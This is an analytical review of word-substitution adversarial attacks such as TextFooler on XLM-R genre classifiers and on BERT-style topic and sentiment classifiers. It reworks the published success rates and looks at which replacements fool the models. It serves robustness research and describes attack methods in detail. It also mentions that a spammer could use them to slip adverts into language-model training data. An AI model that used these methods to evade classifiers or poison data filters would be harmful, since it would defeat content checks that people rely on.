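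A genre's keywords are the words that score highest in its texts. Many reflect topics that happen to be common in the genre's training texts. The attack replaces these keywords with those of a different genre. For instance, if the FAQs in a corpus are mostly about hurricanes, it might replace "hurricane" with "album", a word more typical of reviews.

Unlike TextFooler, this attack doesn't use the classifier's scores or try to preserve the meaning. A page of advice on what to do if an album is coming makes no sense, but it is still recognisably advice, so a classifier that relied only on the text's function would keep the label.

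Even when the attack replaced all the keywords, it succeeded against XLM-R on only 15.5% of the English texts and 10.0% of the Russian ones. Lepekhin and Sharoff conclude that XLM-R resists simple keyword attacks, unlike older genre classifiers built on hand-picked features, which they describe as very sensitive to keywords.

The topic of a text can still have a notable effect on such classifiers, which Roussinov and Sharoff measured in a different way. They used a statistical model to score English texts for 25 topics, such as sports, health and law. For each topic they assembled two training sets of the same size and covering the same six genres, one with the texts that scored highest for the topic and one with those that scored lowest. They fine-tuned a classifier on each set and tested both on further texts about the topic. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of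 a classifier's predictions for a genre that are right with the share of that genre's texts that it finds.

| Classifier | Training texts per genre | F1, trained on the topic | F1, trained on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large) | 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 |
| BERT (large) | 30 | 79.5 | 49.9 |
| BERT (large) | 1,000 | 85.1 | 68.8 |

RoBERTa, an English model closely related to XLM-R, lost 25 points on new topics when trained on 30 texts per genre, and still lost 16 points with 1,000. People scored 93% on a sample of the same material.

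These results are compatible with the failure of the keyword attack. Texts about medicine and football differ in many words besides their top keywords, and most of those words remain after the swap. The inserted words also appear without the related words that usually accompany them. An album review would also contain "songs", "band" and "guitar". XLM-R's vector for each word depends on the words around it, so the model may give a stray "album" little weight. The keyword attack therefore tests whether the classifier depends on a short list of words. It evidently doesn't, but it could still depend on topic through many words across the text.

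### TextFooler with different settings

For their second attack, Lepekhin and Sharoff kept TextFooler's basic procedure but made several changes.

They took candidates from FastText vectors, ordinary word embeddings that are available for English, Russian and many other languages. The counter-fitted embeddings in the original attack cover only English, but with FastText a word's nearest neighbours can include its antonyms, other forms of the same word or, for a company name, the name of a competitor ("Google" became "Yahoo" in some of the altered texts). Antonyms do less harm here than in sentiment classification, because changing "cheap" to "expensive" in an advert for flights doesn't change its genre.

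They also allowed the attack to replace stop words, which makes sense against a genre classifier because very common words are some of the best evidence it has. Contracts are full of "shall", and diaries of "I" and "my". An older classifier by Sharoff kept only the most common words of a text and replaced all the others with their parts of speech, so that "Golden Kite Award" would become a string of grammatical labels. It still reached an average precision of about 0.77 in English and 0.75 in Russian.

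The attack now damages the grammar more and can also replace "not". Replacing "not" matters less for genre than for sentiment or entailment, because a news report that states the opposite of the truth is still written as a news report.

Finally, they varied the thresholds, trying 15, 30 and 50 candidates per word (k) and several minimum values for the USE similarity between texts. They give 0.5 as the minimum similarity between words, whereas the minimum in the TextFooler paper is 0.7.

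The untargeted attack succeeded on these shares of the training texts:

| Candidates per word (k) | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32.9% | 47.4% |
| 50 | 35.8% | 51.4% |

Raising the number of candidates from a word's 15 nearest neighbours to its 50 nearest added only three percentage points in English and four in Russian. When none of the first 15 helps, the next 35 seldom do.

The USE threshold made almost no difference, probably because the texts are long. By Sharoff's figures, the average English text has nearly 1,500 words and the average Russian text 1,250, although XLM-R reads at most 512 word fragments at a time. Replacing one word among several hundred barely changes the vector for the whole text, so nearly every candidate will pass the check, whether the threshold is strict or lenient. Jin and colleagues also found that removing the check made little difference on the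 long IMDB reviews.

Successful attacks often replaced only a few words. In English, the median was 3 words for a review and 5.5 for an informational text, but 18 for a personal blog. Lepekhin and Sharoff suggest that reviews and informational texts are easier to attack because their training sets are more biased towards certain topics. Label quality may also matter, since these are the two genres for which Sharoff had no agreement figures. If some labels are doubtful, the classifier will have learned a blurred boundary that a small change may be enough to cross.

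Lepekhin and Sharoff also tried BERT-Attack, a similar method that gets its candidates from BERT instead of fixed word vectors. In initial tests it was much slower than TextFooler and succeeded on fewer than 15% of the English texts, so they did not pursue it. In *WADBERT*, by contrast, TextFooler was the weakest of the attacks tested on malicious web requests.

### Turning wrong predictions into right ones

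Lepekhin and Sharoff also ran what they call a targeted attack. Such attacks usually aim for a particular wrong label, but this one aimed for the correct label. They used the same version of TextFooler but at each step chose the candidate that most increased the score of the true genre. The attack succeeded if the classifier mislabelled the original text but labelled the altered text correctly.

Such a text is not an adversarial example, because the classifier ends up with the right answer. But if replacing a few words with similar ones can correct a mistake, the mistake also depended on the choice of words and not on real uncertainty about the text's purpose.

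With the USE threshold at 0.84, the attack corrected this many texts:

| Candidates per word (k) | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 233 (34.2%) | 317 (57.3%) |
| 30 | 248 (36.4%) | 326 (59.0%) |
| 50 | 254 (37.2%) | 328 (59.3%) |

Lepekhin and Sharoff describe targeted attacks as considerably harder than untargeted ones. The counts seem to support this. With 15 candidates, the untargeted attack succeeded on about 416 English and 686 Russian texts. But the percentages are higher for the targeted attack, at 34.2% against 32.9% in English and 57.3% against 47.4% in Russian. The counts and percentages can both be correct only if the two sets of percentages have different denominators.

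### Are Russian texts easier to attack?

Those denominators also matter when comparing the languages. Lepekhin and Sharoff report that TextFooler was more effective in Russian, by about 15 percentage points. They add that TextFooler attacks only texts the classifier gets right, and that the classifier did better in Russian, so it had more Russian texts to attack. Dividing the counts by the percentages gives an estimate of the size of this effect.

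For the targeted attack with 15 candidates, the number of English texts was 233/0.342, or about 681, and the number of Russian texts was 317/0.573, or about 553. The rows for 30 and 50 candidates give the same totals, apart from rounding. For the untargeted attack, the same calculation gives about 1,264 English and 1,447 Russian texts. These are three quarters of the 1,686 and 1,930 texts on Sharoff's website, and 1,447 is exactly the size of the Russian training set in the follow-up paper. (The 2021 paper's own table of corpora has 1,184 English training texts, so the English total is less secure.)

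The untargeted percentages are therefore shares of the whole training corpus, including the texts that the classifier already had wrong. The targeted attack makes sense only for texts with a wrong prediction, so the natural reading is that 681 and 553 are the numbers of misclassified texts. That is an inference, not something that Lepekhin and Sharoff report. If it is right, the attack success rate for the untargeted attack follows by subtraction:

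| Untargeted attack, k = 15 | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| All texts | 1,264 | 1,447 |
| Misclassified before the attack | 681 | 553 |
| Correctly classified before the attack | 583 | 894 |
| Successes | 416 | 686 |
| Successes as a share of all texts | 32.9% | 47.4% |
| Successes as a share of correctly classified texts | 71% | 77% |

The gap between the languages shrinks from 14.5 points to about 5. With 50 candidates, the success rates are 78% and 83%, so the gap is again about 5 points. That is slightly more than chance would usually produce with this many texts, so Russian may still have been slightly easier to attack. But most of the reported difference would come from the classifier's accuracy before the attack.

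The corrected figures also make XLM-R look much less robust. After the attack it would classify only 13% of the English texts and 14% of the Russian ones correctly, close to BERT's 12.5% on AG's News. If the keyword attack's percentages are also shares of all the training texts, that attack looks stronger too, succeeding on 34% of the correctly classified English texts and 16% of the Russian ones. XLM-R would then not be especially resistant to a blind exchange of keywords, at least in English.

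On the same reading, Lepekhin and Sharoff are right that targeted attacks are harder. With 15 candidates, the targeted attack corrected 34% of the misclassified English texts, while the untargeted attack caused errors in 71% of the correctly classified ones. In Russian the rates were 57% and 77%. I would expect such a difference with ten genres, because an untargeted attack can succeed with any of nine wrong labels, while a targeted attack needs a specific one. Accuracy before the attack doesn't explain why the targeted attack did so much better in Russian than in English, since its success rates already exclude correctly classified texts. Perhaps the Russian classifier was closer to choosing the correct label for the texts it got wrong.

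The main reason for caution is that the accuracy implied by these numbers looks low. If XLM-R misclassified 681 of 1,264 English texts and 553 of 1,447 Russian ones, its accuracy in the five-fold procedure was 46% in English and 62% in Russian. Lepekhin and Sharoff report 74.7% and 76.0% for their test corpora, which should have been harder because the texts came from other sources. In the follow-up paper, XLM-R reached 82.2% on held-out texts from the same Russian corpus, although it was also trained on LiveJournal posts. Training on four fifths of the texts would lower the accuracy somewhat, but probably not by 20 points or more.

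If the classifier were about as accurate on the attacked texts as on the test corpora (74.7% in English and 76.0% in Russian), the 416 and 686 successful attacks would give success rates of 44% in English and 62% in Russian. That gap of 18 points is wider than the one Lepekhin and Sharoff reported. However, they remark that the classifier performed better on the Russian texts, which fits accuracies of 46% and 62% better than two nearly equal ones and so favours the smaller gap.

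## What the genre errors look like

Lepekhin and Sharoff print two altered texts, one of which differs from its original by a single word. In this page of about 100 words, a charity asks readers to become members for £5 a year or donate £2 a month. TextFooler changed "this charity" to "that charity" in the first sentence, and XLM-R's prediction changed from Promotion to Argument.

Promotion is still the right label, because the page still contains "help us", "our work" and a request for money. There is only a faint reason for the error, which is that "this charity" sounds like an organisation speaking for itself, while "that charity" sounds like an outsider's comment. The original TextFooler could not have made this replacement, because it skips stop words such as "this". But that restriction would not have protected the classifier much. Lepekhin and Sharoff ran the attack with and without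 stop words and found no big difference in the number of successes.

The other printed example comes from instructions for installing an online poker program. The original reads "you should also try to have at least 100 MB of free space". TextFooler changed "should" to "need" and "try" to "trying", which produced "you need also trying to have", and the prediction changed from Instruction to Review. Each replacement is close in meaning to the original word, but "need" requires "to try" after it, and an attack that swaps one word for another cannot insert the "to". The altered sentence still passed the USE check. Its purpose is also unchanged, since it tells the reader what to do before installing the program. Review may not be entirely wrong for the whole page, though, since a page that explains how to install a poker program might also recommend it.

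### Common replacements

Lepekhin and Sharoff list the most common replacements in successful English attacks, about ten per genre. The table groups some of them by type and adds up their counts across genres. The true totals will be somewhat higher, because the sum leaves out a pair's count in any genre where the pair didn't make the list.

| Type | Replacements and counts |
|---|---|
| Frequent verbs | be → have (54), have → be (42), will → want or wants (40), do → know (30) |
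| Forms of the same word | have → has (18), had → has (14), click → clicking (6), opportunity → opportunities (4) |
| Changes of register | shall → hereof (18), people → individuals (10), person → somebody (8), king → monarch (5) |
| Topic words | nuclear → fissile (7), Google → Yahoo (3), Engadget → Wired (1) |

Several of these are not synonyms. "Will" became "wants" because "will" can also express a wish, although in a manual or a news report it nearly always marks the future. "Hereof" is not a verb, so either the part-of-speech check was turned off or the tagger made a mistake.

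The attack often swapped "have" and "be" in both directions within the same genre. In arguments, it replaced "have" with "be" 13 times and "be" with "have" 8 times. In instructions, it made each change 10 times. If "have" were a sign of argument, removing it from arguments should help the attack and inserting it should not. Lepekhin and Sharoff conclude that the replacements have nothing to do with genre and that the model is unstable, meaning that small changes to its input can cause large changes in its output.

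Bad grammar would explain the pattern equally well. Replacing "have" with "be" nearly always breaks the sentence ("we be received your form"), and so does the reverse ("the form must have signed"). The classifier was fine-tuned mostly on correct sentences, so it may be reacting to the grammatical errors rather than to either verb. One could test this with errors that keep the same words, such as changes in word order, but Lepekhin and Sharoff did not.

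The counts also favour common words. Almost every English text contains "have" and "be", so those verbs will top a list of replacements even if replacing a rarer word did more to mislead the classifier in each text. In the legal texts, "shall" became "hereof" 18 times and "howsoever" 11 times. Both replacements suit a contract, so they hardly made the texts less legal in style. But a successful attack on a legal text typically changed 26 words, and the list doesn't show which of those changes caused the error.

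### Number of words changed

The table gives the median number of words that a successful attack changed in each genre. The last column shows how well XLM-R recognises each genre without an attack. It comes from *Estimating Confidence of Predictions of Individual Classifiers and Their Ensembles*, where Lepekhin and Sharoff trained the model on the same Russian corpus and tested it on held-out texts.

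| Genre | Words changed, English | Words changed, Russian | F1 without attack, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 26 | 20 | 0.76 |
| Fiction | 19 | 12 | 0.69 |
| Personal | 18 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Instruction | 16.5 | 23.5 | 0.76 |
| Argument | 12 | 12 | 0.73 |
| Promotion | 12 | 25 | 0.94 |
| Academic | 11 | 18 | 0.88 |
| News | 10 | 21 | 0.94 |
| Information | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.66 |
| Review | 3 | 3.5 | 0.71 |

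Lepekhin and Sharoff attribute the ease of attacking reviews and informational texts to topical bias. They suggest that legal texts, fiction and personal blogs are hard to attack because their training texts are less tied to particular topics.

The keywords extracted for each English genre partly support this explanation. Those for fiction include "said", "could" and "upon", and those for legal texts include "shall", "article" and "paragraph", none of which belongs to a particular topic. Informational texts have "secretariat", "Iran" and "mines", apparently from documents on disarmament. But the keywords for instructions are "tap", "device", "screen" and "settings", which suggests a heavy bias towards phones and computers, and instructions still took 16.5 word changes. Promotion, whose keywords include the names of three impotence drugs, took as many changes as argument.

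Topical bias is also a questionable explanation for these errors, because a near-synonym usually belongs to the same topic as the word it replaces. Replacing "nuclear" with "fissile", for example, doesn't change the topic of an article about nuclear weapons. A classifier that relied on the general topic of a text should therefore resist TextFooler fairly well. Topical bias would make it vulnerable only if it had tied a genre to a few specific words. Reviews may be such a case, since their top keyword is "google" and their most common replacement is "Google" to "Yahoo", but that replacement occurred only three times. None of the replacements listed for informational texts involves any of that genre's ten keywords.

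The Russian results fit the explanation less well. Personal blogs took 18 changes in English and only 6 in Russian, while promotion took 12 in English and 25 in Russian. Reviews and informational texts come last in both languages, but the two rankings don't agree for the other eight genres (their rank correlation is about −0.3). The bias could differ between the two corpora, but the paper lists keywords only for English.

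The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation. In Russian, the attack generally had to change more words in the genres that XLM-R recognises best. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.84, which is high even for only ten genres. When the classifier recognises a genre poorly, many of its correct answers will be narrow ones that a few changes can overturn. Informational texts have the lowest F1, which the follow-up paper attributes to their variety, since the class covers encyclopedias, dictionaries, CVs and product specifications. There are no comparable figures for held-out texts from the English corpus. XLM-R recognised informational texts very well on the English test set (F1 of 0.94), but those all came from Wikipedia, whose articles are much more alike than the mixed texts under attack.

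Text length could also affect the medians. A contract is usually longer than a customer review, so 26 words may be a smaller share of the contract than 3 words are of the review. Lepekhin and Sharoff do not give text lengths by genre, so the perturbed-word rates are unknown. However, XLM-R's limit of 512 word fragments limits this effect if the classifier reads only the start of each text. Length also seems unlikely to explain why Russian blogs needed only a third as many changes as English ones. The medians also cover only successful attacks. If the attack succeeded only on the reviews most vulnerable to it, the median for reviews would be low even though most reviews were hard to attack.

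The paper has no confusion matrix, the table that counts how often a classifier mistakes each class for each other class, so we don't know how often the altered texts moved to each genre. The follow-up lists the most common mistakes when there is no attack. On held-out Russian texts, XLM-R labelled 22% of the fiction, 21% of the informational texts and 12% of the personal ones as Argument. Argument seems to be the model's most common wrong label, and the charity page also ended up labelled Argument. An attack would probably move many texts between the same genres, but one example can't confirm this.

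### When a synonym changes the right label

Genre depends partly on style, so replacing a word with a synonym can keep the meaning of a text but change its correct label. The "why" and "wherefore" example from Morris and colleagues is an extreme case, because the period of a passage is entirely a matter of style. They also rewrite a line of Shakespeare as "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" This keeps the meaning and grammar, but "gonna" was first recorded in 1806, so a reader may suspect that someone has tampered with the line. They say this breaks a different constraint, that an altered text should not arouse suspicion. For a classifier that dates texts, "gonna" would also be evidence of a later date.

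Most of the genre replacements leave the text's genre unchanged. A fairy tale about a monarch is still a fairy tale, and an advert with "have" changed to "has" may be ungrammatical but is still an advert. The doubtful cases are texts with many changes of register. In legal texts, the attack changed "terms" to "terminology", "conditions" to "situations" and "person" to "somebody". Each change makes the language slightly less legal. A contract that sets out its "terminology and situations" and refers to "somebody" throughout no longer reads like a contract, and a lawyer might take it for a parody or a bad translation.

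Whether the altered contract is still a legal text depends on the definition of genre. The corpus annotators scored texts by function, and the contract is still meant to lay down binding rules, so Legal remains the correct label. Kessler and colleagues' older definition combines purpose with formal cues, so a text that loses enough of those cues might no longer belong to its genre. Lepekhin and Sharoff counted every changed prediction as an error. They found the replacements convincing but report no test in which other people labelled the altered texts, so the share of texts whose genre is in doubt is unknown. It is probably small for reviews, where the attack typically changed three words, and larger for legal texts.

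Researchers could measure how far an attack shifts the style of a text. *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* (2026) did this for programs that rewrite texts to protect their writers' privacy. It scored each text before and after rewriting on four dimensions from the linguist Douglas Biber, each based on grammatical features that distinguish kinds of writing. The rewritten texts drifted from the originals on all four dimensions, but the drift was far smaller for DP-MLM, which replaces words one at a time, than for a method that paraphrases. Word substitution is therefore probably one of the gentler ways to alter a text, though it still shifts the style in a measurable direction. Scoring texts altered in attacks on genre classifiers the same way would show whether altered contracts, for example, had moved towards the style of their new label.

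### What genre classifiers rely on

The replacements indirectly show what XLM-R has learned about genre. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021) looked for the important words more directly in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*. They fine-tuned XLM-R on 38,760 English web texts in eight genres, including How-to, Narrative and Opinion, and used integrated gradients to calculate how much each word contributed to each correct prediction. A single training run can pick up accidental patterns, so they trained the classifier 100 times on different random splits of the texts and kept only words that ranked among a text's 20 most important in more than 60% of the runs.

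Some of the surviving keywords reflect the genre's function. How-to texts had "how", "tips" and "tutorial", and discussions had "question", "forum" and "answer". Others reflect topic, such as "Bundesliga", "NBA" and "Kardashians", which counted as evidence of narrative because that class includes news and sports reports. The top keyword for opinion was "psalms". On average, 82 of a genre's top 100 keywords were unique to that genre.

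"Have" and "be" dominate TextFooler's replacements but are not among the top keywords of any genre. These findings are compatible because "Bundesliga" has no synonym for an attack to use, and Rönnqvist and colleagues filtered out words that matter only occasionally. TextFooler needs a word it can replace in a way that lowers the score for the text at hand, and a common verb may be the best it can find.

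These classifiers do worse on topics missing from their training texts, which confirms that they rely on topical words. Roussinov and Sharoff measured an average loss of 16 points for RoBERTa with 1,000 training texts per genre, but the loss varied widely by topic. When the training texts avoided the test topic, F1 fell from 96.0 to 62.3 on software and from 92.4 to 59.4 on one of the two political topics, but only from 97.3 to 95.3 on geography.

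They trained text generators to write synthetic texts in each genre from keywords on the missing topic, and added these texts to the training set. The average F1 rose from 78.8 to 81.7. It rose from 62.3 to 79.1 on software but fell from 93.8 to 88.5 on business. When they shuffled the genre labels of the synthetic texts, the average gain disappeared, so it had come from seeing examples of each genre on the new topic and not from exposure to the topic's vocabulary alone.

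Roussinov and Sharoff also gave ChatGPT five examples of each of two genres and asked it to list criteria for telling the genres apart, then classify another text. It chose correctly 83% of the time when the examples were on the same topic as that text and 42% of the time when they were not. People chose correctly 88% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but with 72 trials the difference between 42% and 50% could easily be chance. Some of the criteria ChatGPT listed were about topic, such as that the texts of one genre were about musicians and their careers. In the later study by Roussinov and colleagues, all six large language models scored 9 to 22 percentage points lower when the examples were on other topics.

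### Confidence and ensembles

Lepekhin and Sharoff's follow-up, *Estimating Confidence of Predictions of Individual Classifiers and Their Ensembles*, examines whether a classifier's confidence can reveal its mistakes. The ordinary confidence scores are not much help, because XLM-R and RuBERT, a Russian version of BERT, gave their chosen label a median score of about 0.98 but mislabelled around a fifth of the texts.

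The paper used a different measure. It ran each text through the classifier ten times, each time switching off a random 10% of the network's units, a technique called dropout. It then combined the ten sets of scores and took the highest combined score as the confidence. If dropout keeps changing the answer, the combined scores spread over several genres and the confidence is low. Like an attack, this tests whether a prediction survives small changes.

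The classifiers were trained on a mixture of the Russian genre corpus and more than 10,000 LiveJournal posts, and tested on other texts from both. XLM-R's confidence was on average 0.211 higher when its prediction was right than when it was wrong. For an ensemble that combined the scores of XLM-R, RuBERT and a simple statistical classifier, the difference was 0.217.

These figures only weakly support the paper's conclusion that ensembles are more robust. On a second measure, which compares how right and wrong predictions rank by confidence, XLM-R scored 0.816 and the ensemble 0.815. The ensemble was slightly more accurate, at 82.8% against 82.2% on the genre corpus and 77.4% against 75.7% on LiveJournal. None of these figures measures resistance to attack, because all the mistakes were on unaltered texts.

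XLM-R's confidence gap was smallest for informational texts (0.109) and reviews (0.118), the two genres where TextFooler needed the fewest changes to fool the classifier. It was 0.282 for news and 0.309 for promotion. High confidence is therefore least reassuring for informational texts and reviews.

In the follow-up, XLM-R trained only on the genre corpus recognised promotion well in that corpus (F1 of 0.94) but poorly on LiveJournal (0.26). Lepekhin and Sharoff attribute the gap to topic, since the corpus had no adverts for websites or internet services and LiveJournal had many. That can't be the full explanation, because a classifier trained on LiveJournal posts reached only 0.48. Promotion in a blog may be hard to recognise on any topic, perhaps because it often looks like a personal post.

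### Author profiling

The closest parallel to the genre attack is work on author profiling, which predicts facts about a writer from their style. In *Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild*, Emmery, Kádár and Chrupała (2021) extended TextFooler-style word replacement to hide an author's gender in tweets, using a transformer to propose the replacements. They assumed an attacker who is a writer seeking privacy, with no access to the classifier or its training data, so they developed the attack on a substitute classifier trained on a separate and only roughly labelled corpus.

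The altered tweets also fooled classifiers that the attack had never queried, pushing their performance below chance. A classifier that had only lost its evidence would perform at about chance, so the replacements must have added evidence for the wrong answer. By contrast, the much longer IMDB reviews that Jin and colleagues altered rarely fooled classifiers other than the one attacked.

A genre label describes the text itself, so if word substitutions change the text enough, a new label can be correct. Author profiling avoids this problem because substitutions can't change a fact about the writer, such as gender, however much they change the style.

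### Current genre classifiers

Many genre classifiers in use in 2025 and 2026 are built on XLM-R, the model that Lepekhin and Sharoff attacked. X-GENRE, the fine-tuned classifier in the comparison by Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, is the base-sized XLM-R trained on English and Slovenian texts in eight genres. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* uses the larger XLM-R, trained on web texts with 25 genre labels in nine main categories.

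The HPLT classifier can give a text several labels or none, and it gave more than one to 23.6% of the English documents and none to 2.5%. Allowing several labels suits mixed texts better than forcing a single choice, but it also makes it harder to say whether an attack succeeded. If the charity page's label had changed from Promotion to both Promotion and Argument, few people would call the new answer wrong.

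Much of the current demand for genre labels comes from developers who select web pages for training language models. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts pages by topic and, separately, by format, which it defines by "style, intent and venue". Its 24 formats were refined with the help of a large language model. Most of them are genres, such as the news articles, legal notices, user reviews, tutorials and personal blogs listed in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025). *propella-1* (2026) labels documents by "content type", meaning their functional structure and purpose, and allows several types per document.

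There seems to be no published word-substitution attack on any of these newer systems, and the 2021 experiment may be the only one on a neural genre classifier. The newer XLM-R classifiers have larger or more varied training sets, which should make them less dependent on single words. But they have the same architecture and pretraining as the model that was fooled by a single "that". A spammer who wanted to get an advert into a training set as a knowledge article would have a reason to try the attack on them.

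## Errors in topic, sentiment and entailment prediction

Word substitutions can upset topic predictions, but it takes many replacements, even though topic depends more on particular words than genre does. TextFooler had to change 22.0% of the words in AG's News articles to reduce BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%. In its attack on BERT with IMDB film reviews, it changed 6.1% of the words.

Part of that difference comes from text length, since changing a smaller percentage of a long review still means changing more words. *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) allows a fairer comparison. The researchers attacked BERT on AG's News and on Yelp reviews of at most 80 words, so the average lengths were almost equal (44 and 46 words). TextFooler changed 24% of the words in the news items and 16% in the reviews. One or two replacements were enough for 26% of the altered reviews but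 only 11% of the altered news items.

Topic predictions are harder to change than sentiment predictions, probably because a news item contains several words that point to its topic, and a near-synonym of a sports word is often another sports word. The verdict of a short review, by contrast, may depend on one adjective.

### Which topics get confused

There seems to be no published table showing which AG's News topics classifiers mistake for which others under TextFooler. Jin and colleagues report only totals. The available evidence comes from classifiers' ordinary mistakes and from other attacks.

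*A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022) reports that, without any attack, the most common confusion is between Business and Science/Technology. The classifier mislabeled Business items as Science/Technology more often than the reverse. Many of these items were about technology companies, and the classifier treated "google" as a technology word. Either label is defensible for such items, so an attack should need few changes to alter the predicted label.

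*On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas, 2024) gives a breakdown by topic, though for an LSTM and a different kind of attack from TextFooler. The table shows the percentage of items from each topic that the attack caused the model to assign to each other topic.

| Original topic | To World | To Sports | To Business | To Science/Technology |
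|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | – | 2.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Sports | 27.7 | – | 0 | 0.7 |
| Business | 9.8 | 0.7 | – | 14.9 |
| Science/Technology | 14.5 | 0.3 | 18.2 | – |

Business and Science/Technology are again often mistaken for each other, and items from all the other topics are misclassified as World. Many of these are sports reports, perhaps because World is the vaguest of the four topics and sports reports are full of the names of countries and cities.

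However, this attack generates a new text instead of replacing words with synonyms. It converts the original into a vector, shifts the vector in a direction that increases the classifier's error, and has a second network write a text from the result. The new text can be a different story. Even without the shift, the network turned a report on American cyclists at the Athens Olympics into one about Australian cricketers in India. The table therefore shows which topics lie close together for this classifier, but replacing words with synonyms may not change the predicted topic in the same ways.

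Some printed examples of word substitution do follow other routes. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, moved an item from World to Sports by changing "killer" to "slayer", which cut the classifier's confidence in World from 98.2% to 1.6%. They moved another from Science/Technology to Business by changing "slammer" to "jailhouse". (Slammer was also the name of a computer worm, so the change may have removed a real clue.)

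In an example from *A Modified Word Saliency-Based Adversarial Attack on Text Classification Models* (2024), the attack changed the predicted topic from Science/Technology to Sports. The text compares the actor and former wrestler known as The Rock with Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the attack replaced "Rock" with "careen" and "new" with "raw", among other changes. A text about film stars doesn't fit any of the four labels, so it is hard to call the second prediction worse than the first.

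The supply of candidate words also limits which wrong labels an attack can produce. *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020) describes an attack that tries to make LSTM classifiers assign a chosen wrong label, using candidates from the GloVe embeddings. The paper tests it on political posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions sorted into six broad topics. With 200 candidates per word, the attack succeeded on 100% of the posts when aiming for recreation, 94% for science and 87% for religion, but only 1% for computers. It changed 37% of the words on average when aiming for recreation and 9% when aiming for computers, because political words have few neighbours that suggest computing.

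A topic's vulnerability also depends on the classifier's other labels. *SemAttack* (2022) attacked a classifier that sorts Chinese news headlines into 14 topics. Sports headlines were the hardest to move to another topic, and horoscopes were the easiest. Technology and entertainment were the easiest topics to move headlines into, and the lottery was the hardest. In the AG's News table above, by contrast, the attack moved sports items nearly twice as often as world news.

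Substitutions can also change which topic is correct. Maulana, Basuki and Wardhana (2025), in *Exploiting vulnerabilities of machine learning models in medical text*, ran TextFooler on patients' descriptions of lung complaints, sorted into eight classes. The accuracy of MedBERT, a BERT model pretrained on medical text, fell from 99.97% to 14.6%. They suspect the first figure is unrealistically high and mention overfitting as a possible cause. In the successful attack they print, TextFooler changed "mucus" to "pus", "chest" to "lungs" and several other words, and the predicted label changed from obstructive lung disease to infectious disease. Pus is a sign of infection, so the new label is not obviously wrong.

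### Rare words and words from other topics

Hauser and colleagues looked at what the attacks do to a text's vocabulary. They counted how often each replaced word and each replacement occurred in the training set. They also worked out which class each word was most typical of, using its relative frequency:

r(w, c) = occurrences of w in class c / total number of words in class c.

A word is most typical of the class where r is highest. The table gives the median number of occurrences and the share of words most typical of the text's correct class. The PWWS attack takes its candidates from WordNet. BAE resembles BERT-Attack but has a much stricter sentence-similarity check.

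| Attack and dataset | Occurrences, original word | Occurrences, replacement | Typical of correct class, original word | Typical of correct class, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, AG's News | 736 | 18 | 67.3% | 24.6% |
| PWWS, AG's News | 889 | 24 | 60.0% | 16.1% |
| BERT-Attack, AG's News | 585 | 344 | 65.9% | 22.9% |
| BAE, AG's News | 617 | 4 | 52.7% | 9.3% |
| TextFooler, Yelp | 4,240 | 19 | 72.8% | 44.6% |

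TextFooler thus replaces common words that suggest the right topic with rare words that mostly suggest other topics. Hauser and colleagues remark that nobody would be surprised if this fooled a bag-of-words model, a simple classifier that uses only which words a text contains. BERT also uses word order and context, but evidently not enough to make up for the change of vocabulary.

The 24.6% is close to chance, because with four topics, a word picked at random would be most typical of the correct one about 25% of the time. TextFooler's replacements therefore remove evidence for the right topic but are no more typical of wrong topics than random words would be. The Yelp figure is also fairly close to chance, which is 50% with two classes. PWWS and BAE fall further below chance, but some of their replacements may not occur in the training set and so can't be typical of any class.

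Other studies have found the same shift towards rare words. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, ran six attacks, including TextFooler, against three classifiers on IMDB and AG's News. For each text, they averaged how often its n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) occurred in the training set. The attacks lowered this average in 91.3% of the adversarial examples for single words, 93.5% for pairs, 87.3% for runs of three and 72.6% for runs of four. The last figure is lower mainly because many four-word runs, in both the original and the attacked texts, never occur in the training set.

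Some substitutions can be detected from the frequency of word pairs but not of single words. In one film review, an attack changed "impressed by" to "stunning by". "Stunning" occurs more often in the training set than "impressed" (22 times against 6), but "stunning by" never occurs there. "Stunning by" is also ungrammatical, so a fall in pair frequency partly measures broken grammar.

Figures in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) count against the idea that the attacks work mainly because classifiers can't handle rare words. The paper includes two simple attacks that pick words at random and replace them with WordNet synonyms. One picks the synonym at random, while the other picks the synonym that most reduces the score of the correct label. On IMDB, both replaced words that occurred about 2,000 times in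 training with words that occurred about 30 to 40 times (geometric means). But RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.3% under the first attack and to 41.5% under the second.

The two attacks made the text's vocabulary rarer by nearly the same amount, so the difference must come from which synonyms they chose. Synonyms of common words are usually rarer. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), people who tried to fool a classifier by hand also chose rarer words, as did all four automated attacks in the study. The results for BERT-Attack also suggest that success doesn't depend mainly on rarity. Its replacements were fairly common, with a median of 344 occurrences, but it succeeded on 79.4% of the AG's News items, close to TextFooler's 85.0%.

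Rarity has some effect on accuracy. When Lu and colleagues made random substitutions in IMDB reviews, a convolutional classifier did worse on texts whose n-grams had become rarer than on those whose n-grams had become more common. When Mozes and colleagues restricted attacks to replacements as common as the original word, the attacks became much weaker, but the restriction also left fewer candidate words, which would weaken any attack.

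### Sentiment

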